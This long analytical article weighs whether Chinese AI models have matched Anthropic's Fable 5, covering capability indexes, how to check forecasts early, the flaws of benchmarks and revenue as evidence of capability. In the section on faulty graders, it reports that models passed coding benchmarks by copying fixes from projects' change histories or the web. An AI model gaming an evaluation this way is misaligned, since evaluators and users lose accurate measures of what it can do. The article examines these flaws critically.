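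| A government institute finds it no worse than Fable 5 | Open, and may end undecided | Published tests cover earlier Chinese models |
| Firms accept as much of its paid work | Cannot decide | Nobody seems to have published a blind comparison |

The Code Arena result is weak evidence of general ability, as Kimi K3's mathematics scores show. The second verdict is more interesting but provisional, and finding Fable 5's score on version 4.3.2 would settle it.

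The ECI version could be very close. In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3 had 157.3 points and Fable 5 had 162.5. In July, the interval around Fable 5's score extended 2 points below it. If that was still true in September, a Chinese model needed about 160.5 points to reach that interval. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a little over three months after Kimi K3. At Moonshot's usual pace, it would have gained 3.7 points and reached 161, which is just enough, though still below Fable 5's own score. Its poor results on hard science questions, which matter a good deal on the ECI, are a reason to expect a lower score.

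The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in October, uses the same kind of statistics as the ECI to keep one scale over time. EconoTimes reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model on this index within 93 days. Counting back from 23 October puts the American model's release at about 22 July, six weeks after Fable 5's. If that model was the best in the world when it came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro has passed Fable 5 too. But EconoTimes doesn't name the model, which could be a cheaper one of lower ability. The article also says that Amazon's Ergo model took 177 days to reach Fable 5's level, so the index evidently has a score for Fable 5 that could be compared directly with Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

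A government verdict is the least likely to arrive. The UK institute's July result covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and in April its US counterpart had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. A test of Kimi K3.1 Pro would also be harder to interpret. According to the business site Inc. Russia, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and says the model is weaker at finding security flaws as a result. If an institute tested mainly for hacking, its results would reflect that decision as well as Moonshot's technical skill.

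Tang and Musk were both probably right from October onwards on the charitable reading, which requires a match on at least one index. The strict reading requires both indexes and a government test, so neither prediction can be judged on it yet. Teortaxes' estimate was close for one made in June. Its window opened on 1 November, nine days after Kimi K3.1 Pro launched and three days before Moonshot published the model's weights.

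Tang can't yet claim to have beaten the baseline, because the baseline and the outcome use different measures. The seven-month baseline comes from the ECI, but the wait of probably about four and a half months was for a match on the Artificial Analysis index, where lags tend to be shorter. The proper test is whether a Chinese model released by 31 December equals Fable 5 on the ECI.

If Kimi K3.1 Pro falls short there, his chances are poor. Seven of the ten past waits lasted longer than the time between 9 June and 4 December. Counted from 9 June, only two of those seven would end by 31 December, and all seven would end by 31 March. The delay to GLM-5.5 makes it even less likely that a model from his own company will fulfil the prediction at the last minute.

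### Checking before the deadline

A prediction that something will happen by a certain date can come true at any time before then, but it can fail only once the date has passed, so early tallies overstate accuracy. Suppose ten people each predict on 1 January that a different event will happen by 31 December, and five turn out to be right. If two of the events have happened by the end of April, a tally on that day shows two correct predictions and no wrong ones. The final tally at the end of the year shows five correct and five wrong.

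An early check should therefore list the open forecasts beside the settled ones. On 4 December it was too early to say that Musk or Tang had been wrong about the ECI, and counting only their successes would make both look more accurate than they may turn out to be.

A prediction that something will *not* happen by a date can fail early but can succeed only at the end. The narrow reading of "Probably Q1" includes a prediction of this kind, because it means that no match will come before January and that the first will come by the end of March. A match in 2026 would therefore refute it before the quarter began. If Kimi K3.1 Pro did match Fable 5 in October, Musk was wrong on this reading for the Artificial Analysis index, though right on the looser one.

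Epoch AI might score Kimi K3.1 Pro in January, after Tang's deadline. He should still get the credit if the score is high enough, because the model was out in October. The rule, set in advance, should require the model to be public by the deadline and allow scores for it until, say, three months later. Without a cut-off for scores, someone could keep the question open for years.

### Forecasts that may change their own outcome

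A forecast about an AI race can affect the race. If American officials believe that China is about to catch up, they may restrict chips or access to models, and so delay the event. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, heard this reasoning from several people on a visit to Washington. They told her that the US should have stricter export controls and measures against distillation, so that it would be far enough ahead to slow down its own development safely. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

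Qian argues that people believe in an imminent Chinese victory more out of anxiety than because of measured ability, since Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year. China lacks the advanced chips needed to use power for AI, so the advantage people cite, an electricity supply about twice as large as America's, is of limited help. If she is right, even a poorly supported forecast can lead to new restrictions.

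A forecast can also make the predicted outcome more likely. Zhipu was considering a multibillion-dollar share sale within days of Tang's remark. A founder who persuades investors that his company will soon match the leader can spend their money on the computing power needed to catch up.

There is little sign that the June exchange had either effect. Tom's Hardware links the new rental rules to the Megaspeed affair. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips and of training on Anthropic's model, so officials were reacting to a product. Since 16 October, Beijing has also required registration for exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models. All of these measures might have come about even if neither man had posted anything.

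A checker should judge a forecast by what happened even if the forecast changed events, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Comparing the forecast with a baseline removes part of the unfairness. If new chip rules delay Chinese models by three months, the delay disrupts the seven-month rule as much as it disrupts Tang's forecast. The comparison is least fair to a forecaster whose warning persuades a government to act, since acting on the warning makes it look wrong.

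## What benchmark scores say about useful work

In his June follow-up, Musk claimed that the usefulness of Anthropic's models barely shows in benchmark results but does show in revenue. If he is right about benchmarks, a Chinese model could match Fable 5 on every index and still be much less useful to its users. The evidence comes from audits of the benchmarks and from studies that compare scores with finished work.

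### Why a score can mislead

Developers can train a model on material that closely resembles a benchmark's tasks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that many companies choose which training data to buy based on the benchmarks where they trail. Overdoing this is called "benchmaxxing", which he defines as focusing a model on the test sets until its real performance differs meaningfully from its scores. He thinks a subtle form of it is standard practice at a remarkable number of companies. American data vendors now also sell to Chinese developers, who may be buying many of the same practice tasks as their American rivals.

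Lambert thinks Zhipu probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because a high place on the Artificial Analysis index directly affects its share price. He estimates that Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, while the American companies first spend months on testing, so Zhipu also has more time to work on its scores. He still believes GLM-5.3's scores are real, but expects the model to be narrower than Fable 5. American models can have this problem too, as Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have very mixed reputations despite excellent scores.

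Training a model on thousands of programming exercises makes it better at programming, but its benchmark score is misleading when the improvement doesn't carry over to jobs unlike those exercises.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what users care about. Most benchmark tasks are short and fully specified, whereas an employee often has to find out first what the customer wants. An average of 80% could mean a model always solves the same 80% of tasks, or it solves every task four times in five. In the first case a user can learn which tasks to hand over, but in the second someone has to check every result. Few scores reflect the price of an answer or how well it fits a company's existing code and habits.

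### Faulty graders and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, shows how much can go wrong even in a careful benchmark. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The patch must pass a set of automated tests that the model can't see, which check both that the problem is fixed and that everything else still works.

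OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description didn't, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in it. One set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working patch that uses another name fails.

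The 59.4% applies only to those hard problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500 if the rest are sound, still well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10%. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would then score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, which left little room for better models to score higher.

A model can still pass a faulty problem if it has memorized the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details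 of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. The best score on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, starting before the recommendation. In its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI judged about 30% of the 731 public tasks to be broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had found 27.4% broken, and a panel of engineers had found 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. OpenAI's figure is probably higher partly because it also includes tasks whose tests are lax enough to pass an incomplete fix.

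By OpenAI's counts, a model that solved every sound task and every task with lax tests would score about 75 to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must also have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions, either by guessing well or through prior exposure to the answers.

Some models looked up the answers to benchmark problems. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that models had copied fixes from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor, which makes coding tools, found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes from these histories or the web, according to a second-hand report by the software company Hyrax (2026). When Cursor closed off the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If those figures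 are right, Opus 4.8 did not need most of the fixes it retrieved, because its score would have fallen by about 55 points if it had needed them all.

Faults like these matter most when two scores are close. A model that scores 80% is almost certainly better at programming than one that scores 23%. But a 3-point gap between two leading models may only mean that one was exposed to more of the answers.

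### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Even a sound test may check less than an employer would. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

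The reviewers also judged 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated ones. The projects would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, because some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

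This study also contains the most direct support for Musk's claim. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the automated tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, but the maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in code quality, a difference the automated scores did not reflect. This is only one comparison, and the models are now more than a year old.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had only one attempt, while a human developer can revise after getting comments, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. It also found that approval was rising more slowly than the automated score, but this result was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best at the time of their release.

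### Whether developers finish more work

A patch that passes review is useful only if getting it took less effort than writing it by hand. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of this at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a random draw with even odds decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

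The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted savings of 39%, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%. A checker should therefore give little weight to users' reports that a model saves them time. The result applies to an unusually hard setting, since the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well.

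The first METR trial's result is also out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, because 30 to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One wrote that they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR calls the data very weak evidence of how large the saving is.

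Observational studies have much larger samples, but they don't assign AI use at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The average number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

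That figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect was 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave only about 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these two estimates are too low because they count none of the company-wide rise as an effect of AI.

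The additional pull requests were larger than before, and the company didn't have to undo a greater share of them. But each reviewer had twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain could be due to chance. Fit with existing work therefore seems to matter a great deal, and most benchmarks don't measure it. The researchers note that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

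The researchers also couldn't link output to benchmark scores. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during this period, and both scored much higher than earlier models on coding tests. But output was rising anyway, and a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what happens further along. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Commits, which are saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. They rose by 140% when developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that also work alone. With all three kinds of tool, the effect shrank at each later stage:

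| Stage of the work | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The authors explain this with bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with only coding and review, weighted equally, shows how strong the effect is:

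output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × review^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A much better coding model might therefore add little to what a company ships until review gets faster too.

Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen moderately overall, but total use of new apps had not increased. The data don't include software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where much of the benefit could be.

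### Tests built from paid work

Some benchmarks avoid many of these problems by using real assignments and human judges. OpenAI's GDPval takes its tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI says that experts write the tasks privately, which reduces the risk of leaks, and that trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. When GDPval came out in September 2025, the reviewers judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the professional's on nearly half of the tasks.

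The Remote Labor Index produced a very different result a month later, with a best score of 2.5%. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, which together are worth more than $140,000 and represent over 6,000 hours of work. Scale AI, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. An agent has to complete the whole project, such as an architectural drawing, an animation or a web app. Human evaluators then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as quality that a paying client would accept.

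So a model could match a professional on half of one set of paid tasks and on almost none of another. Both tests cover useful work, but few freelance clients would pay for an animation that is mostly right but still has errors.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports scores of 4.2% for Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the Fable 5 score to July 2026. In nine months the best agent went from about 6 successful projects to about 39, with Fable 5 falling short of the professional on the remaining projects, roughly 200.

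The results also show a wider gap between Anthropic's models than the general indices do. Fable 5 scored only a few points above Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, but its automation rate was nearly twice as high. Musk's claim is half right here, because the difference in usefulness was much larger than the index suggested but still showed up on a benchmark.

### The case for trusting scores

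Scores on different benchmarks are much more closely related than they would be if each benchmark measured only its own quirks. Before Kimi K3 had an official ECI score, scaling01 estimated that score at 158.3 from the model's Artificial Analysis score, using the relationship between the two indices for earlier models. Epoch AI's figure in September was 157.3. A single number for general ability can also predict scores on individual tests. Claude 3 Opus's ability on Anthropic's version of the ECI implies a score slightly below 50% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the model scored 50.4%. This is weaker evidence than the Kimi K3 estimate, because the GPQA Diamond score may have been used to estimate the model's ability.

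If one general ability accounts for much of the variation in benchmark scores, a model that does better on benchmarks should usually be better at work too. Fable 5 fits this pattern, since it led both the Remote Labor Index and the Artificial Analysis index in July. Training to the test can't easily explain a sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index, where human evaluators judge freelance projects.

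But a strong correlation across several generations of models is less useful for comparing two models from the same month. Models have improved at nearly everything since Claude 2, so almost any two tests will rank Fable 5 above it. scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 had an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that range covers more than six months of progress, while Musk and Tang disagreed over roughly three months.

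### GLM-5.2's uneven results

GLM-5.2, the model that prompted the June exchange, did well on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs with an AI model as the judge. 华尔街见闻 reported that it scored 34.3 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can train a small model, behind Opus 4.8's 37.2 and ahead of GPT-5.5's 28.4. On long programming jobs, it was within a point of Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE but scored only 13.0 to Opus 4.8's 26.0 on SWE-Marathon.

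One general ability can't easily account for both coding results. The ECI's formula calculates the gap in ability between two models from the difference in the log-odds of their scores, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved. That difference is 0.04 on FrontierSWE and 0.86 on SWE-Marathon. Dividing by the slope of 0.2 from the earlier example gives a gap of 0.2 ECI points on FrontierSWE, which is almost nothing, and 4.3 points on SWE-Marathon, which is nearly four months of progress at the frontier. This assumes that the two tests have similar slopes.

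The length of the tasks may explain some of the difference, because small weaknesses add up over a long job. Suppose one mistake ruins a job. A model that gets each step right 98.7% of the time completes a 10-step job 88% of the time, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 82% of the time. Over 100 steps, their success rates fall to 27% and 13%, so the first model completes about twice as many jobs as the second, even though the two look similar on short tasks.

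But FrontierSWE also has long tasks, so length can't be the whole explanation. Zhipu may have had more training data resembling FrontierSWE, or the difference may be partly due to chance if SWE-Marathon has few tasks.

The GDPval-AA result is encouraging for a company that wants reports and spreadsheets and will check them, but it is poor evidence about unsupervised work. METR also suspects that GDPval-AA overstates usefulness as SWE-bench does, and an AI judge may overlook faults that a client would notice. GLM-5.2 was well behind on SWE-Marathon, which is more relevant to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a large programming job.

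### Which tests should count most

Checkers of predictions about usefulness should give most weight to tests in which people accept or reject whole pieces of paid work without knowing who did them. The Remote Labor Index comes closest among the tests with recent scores, but it includes a lot of design and video work and is less informative about ordinary office jobs. GDPval with human judges covers those jobs better. For programming, the best substitute is a set of long tasks with private answers, run by someone other than the model's developer.

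Composite indices are useful for ruling models out. A model 10 points behind another on the ECI is very unlikely to be as useful in general, but one with the same score may or may not be as useful. Scores that a developer reports for its own model on public coding tests deserve the least weight, particularly when models are only a few points apart. Studies of programmers' output measure something closer to real value than any of these scores, but they can rarely show which model is better because people switch between models and tools at work.

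Musk's remark is a fair criticism of the indices that most people quote, but it is too strong as a claim about benchmarks in general. The most informative result for the dispute about Fable 5 would be Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Remote Labor Index, using the same projects and the same standard of judging. The index has only 240 projects, so chance could move a score near 16% by almost 5 points in either direction, and a checker should decide on a margin beforehand. A score of 15% would make Kimi K3.1 Pro about as useful as Fable 5 for this kind of work, and a score of 8% would put it level with Opus 4.8.

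## What revenue says about capability

Musk also claimed that the usefulness of Anthropic's models shows in revenue, and there is a good argument for this. Buyers try a model on their own work and stop paying if the results aren't worth the price. Developers can train a model for a public benchmark, but they can prepare it for the private tasks of thousands of companies only by making it better at such tasks in general. Buyers also notice things that a benchmark score leaves out, such as how much checking the work needs.

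Anthropic's customers could also choose cheaper models. Around 1 September, the best open-weight model was two points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30% of the price, according to Mozilla's figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By the end of that month, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 of revenue in a year, up from about 950 a year earlier, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports. Unless these customers were wasting their money, they were getting some benefit that the two-point lead doesn't measure.

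### Run rate and booked revenue

Headlines about Anthropic's sales usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives $9 billion for the end of 2025 and $47 billion for late May 2026. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) puts the run rate above $65 billion by the end of July. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) reports $81 billion from a filing in November.

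Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, citing an unnamed person, described how Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13 because a year has 13 such periods, and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. For example, $3 billion of usage sales and $700 million of subscriptions would give a run rate of $39 billion + $8.4 billion = $47.4 billion.

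These figures are run rates, not revenue booked over a year. When Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion, its revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 totaled $5.0 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). A run rate is also a poor forecast. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost four times what the $9 billion run rate implied for the whole year. A run rate can also overstate future revenue, for instance if customers rush to try a new model and then leave, because it multiplies one month's revenue by about thirteen.

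Zhipu's figures are even further apart. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million) for the first half of 2026 and a run rate of $1.6 billion in August. J.P. Morgan's analysts expected full-year revenue of about 5 billion yuan (about $740 million), less than half the run rate. These figures can all be right, because Zhipu sold little early in the year and much more by August.

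Companies also differ in how they count revenue. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer counts $100 if it reports gross revenue and $80 if it reports net. Futurum Group says that Anthropic's gross reporting makes its headline figures look larger than those of rivals that report net.

### American and Chinese revenue compared

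Booked revenue is a better basis than run rate for comparing companies. The table shows both, using each company's run rate from the summer. Anthropic's results come from its stock market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, published its own revenue (MiniMax, 2026), and *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026) gives its full loss. *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* (Ekonomim) gives Zhipu's loss and MiniMax's run rate.

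| Company | Revenue, January to June 2026 | Loss, January to June 2026 | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion (operating) | Over $65 billion, end of July |
| Zhipu | $142 million | About $308 million (net) | $1.6 billion, August |
| MiniMax | $117 million | $358 million (net) | $800 million, August |

Moonshot doesn't seem to have published comparable accounts, which is a serious gap because it makes the strongest Chinese models. OpenAI's revenue run rate passed $25 billion earlier in the year, according to The Standard.

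Anthropic's revenue was about 115 times that of the Chinese company Zhipu in the first half of the year, but its run rate in the summer was about 40 times Zhipu's. Someone could quote whichever ratio suits their view of Zhipu, so a checker should give both and say that Zhipu was growing faster.

By either ratio, the revenue gap is far larger than any gap in scores. Ekonomim reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Kimi K3 in August and probably about two points below Fable 5 at the time. Even people who think the index badly understates Fable 5 are unlikely to think it is 40 times as useful.

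The losses are harder to compare. Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly because its convertible notes rose in value along with the company. The operating loss in the table excludes such charges. Profit also fell as the models improved, from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed this mainly to expensive computing capacity and a programme that matches employees' donations.

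### What else moves revenue

A price cut makes a model more useful per dollar but can reduce its revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices for new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Chinese companies give up much more revenue this way. 윤 described their tokens (the small pieces of text that developers charge for) as tens of times cheaper than American ones.

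A shortage of chips limits how much a company can sell. Zhipu acknowledged that limited computing resources were holding back its growth and that shortages at busy times affected its service. Anthropic also ran short, but it could afford $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in a single quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Part of the revenue gap therefore comes from a difference in access to chips, which American export rules have widened.

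Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, up from $120 million a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). MiniMax spent $27 million on selling and distribution. The two companies spent similar shares of their revenue, 19% and 23%, so there is little sign that Anthropic simply bought its lead. But a company with MiniMax's budget can't send salespeople to thousands of large firms, even if its model would suit them.

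Trust and data rules can limit a company's revenue however capable its models are. A bank that isn't allowed to send customer data to a Chinese service won't buy from one, even if its model scores well. Chinese companies can still sell abroad. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China, though some of that came from consumer products, where such rules matter less than in banking.

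**Legal access.** Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, even though Fable 5 was offline for most of the time after its launch. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when customers could use Fable 5 throughout. A checker who used revenue growth to measure the newest model's quality would have got the direction wrong. The slowdown doesn't show that Fable 5 was bad for business, because customers could still buy Anthropic's older models in June, and such rapid growth becomes harder to sustain as a company gets bigger.

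When a company runs the open-weights model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, Zhipu may earn nothing from it, however useful the model is. This applies less to the largest models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for it needs at least 64 specialised chips, so most users have to pay someone to run it, though not necessarily Moonshot, its developer. Zhipu was considering partnerships with foreign cloud companies that would give it a share of the revenue.

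Revenue reflects a new model's usefulness only after a delay. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in the second quarter, so almost all of that quarter's $11.6 billion came from other models. The $47 billion run rate from late May was recent news when Musk posted, but it predates Fable 5's launch. He could have learned from revenue that customers valued Anthropic's earlier models, but not yet how useful Fable 5 was.

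Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include AI companies that were distilling Claude. Five per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year would be over $800 million, about three times what Zhipu and MiniMax earned together. Rivals that pay to copy a model evidently think it is good, but copying it is different from using it for ordinary work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) says this demand may not last because Anthropic is trying to stop the practice.

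### When usage and revenue disagree

Usage and revenue can differ widely on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's count that eight of the ten models with the most tokens there in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. It also cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

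Open-weight models improved a lot in the roughly one year between these periods, so the closed providers' share may have fallen. The August count is also a ranking of models, so it doesn't show the open models' share of all tokens. The two closed models in the top ten could have had more traffic than several of the others combined.

However, a model can lead in usage but trail in revenue even in the same month. Suppose one model handles 60% of a market's tokens at $1 per million, and its only rival handles 40% at $5 per million. For every 100 million tokens, the cheaper model earns $60 and the rival earns $200, so the cheaper model has about 23% of the revenue. Token share can be calculated from revenue share in the same way. If open models cost one-fifth as much as closed ones in 2025, their 4% of revenue would have come from about 17% of the tokens.

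Token counts are also a flawed measure of usefulness. A model that needs twice as many tokens for the same answer looks twice as popular, and a low price encourages people to use a model for jobs of little value. MiniMax says customers used 20 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January. Its August run rate was only about ten times its 2025 revenue. The periods don't match exactly, but MiniMax was probably earning much less per token by the summer.

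Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that the decision to pay for closed models is "workload-specific rather than organization-specific". The same company may use a cheap open model for routine jobs and an expensive closed one for difficult jobs. If he is right, this supports Musk, because buyers pay more where they think the difference in quality matters. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so Krikorian has no obvious reason to favor closed ones.

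### Does revenue follow the ECI?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has observed a tenfold rise in revenue for every 15 points on the ECI, so a gain of d points corresponds to multiplying revenue by 10^(d/15). At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, revenue should multiply by about 8.6 each year.

Anthropic's revenue roughly fits the formula. Its run rate rose ninefold between the end of 2025 and the November filing, a little faster than the formula predicts. The fit is worse over shorter periods. A steady gain of 3.5 points a quarter should raise revenue by 71% each time, but Anthropic's grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

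A relationship like this is also easy to find by accident, because revenue and the ECI have both risen almost without a break. Anthropic's headcount, which grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, would also track the ECI well, though it isn't a measure of a model's ability. Few AI developers have published several years of revenue, so there is little data to separate the effect of better models from the effect of time.

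The formula predicts revenue poorly when companies are compared at the same date, which removes the shared trend. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 had at least matched GPT-5's 150 points by April 2026, so it was at most 12.5 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5, at 162.5. For a 12.5-point gap, the formula predicts that Anthropic would have about seven times Zhipu's revenue. Anthropic's run rate was about 40 times Zhipu's, which would correspond to a gap of 24 points. Zhipu's later models are presumably closer to Fable 5, which makes the mismatch worse.

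This pattern could come from a difference in usefulness that the ECI misses, which would support Musk, but differences in price, chips and sales staff would also produce it. We can't tell from the two companies' total revenue how much each factor contributed.

### Paying for AI and profiting from it

People who treat revenue as evidence of capability assume that buyers know what they are getting. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August 2026 that 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier, even though Anthropic's revenue had risen about twelvefold over roughly the same period.

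The spending may still have been worthwhile. The 37% could be gaining far more than before, and a survey that measures only whether there was any effect wouldn't detect it. A company may also have to reorganise its work before a good model affects profits. But some buyers are clearly still experimenting, or paying because they are afraid of falling behind. In METR's first trial, developers misjudged how much time AI saved them, and there is no reason to think that the managers who approve the spending can't make the same mistake.

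### Better evidence from buyers

A company's total revenue depends on much besides the quality of its model. A checker can better estimate how useful the model is by looking at how the same buyers behave when they have a choice.

A price premium is evidence of greater capability if buyers pay it for the same task. Suppose one model costs $2 per task and produces acceptable work 90% of the time, while another costs $0.50 and succeeds 60% of the time. Each failure takes $10 of an employee's time to fix. Including those fixes, the expensive model costs an average of $2 + $1 = $3 per task and the cheap one $0.50 + $4 = $4.50. A sensible buyer would pay up to $3.50 per task for the better model, seven times the price of the other. If buyers won't pay extra, they probably don't see the difference in quality, or it doesn't matter for that task.

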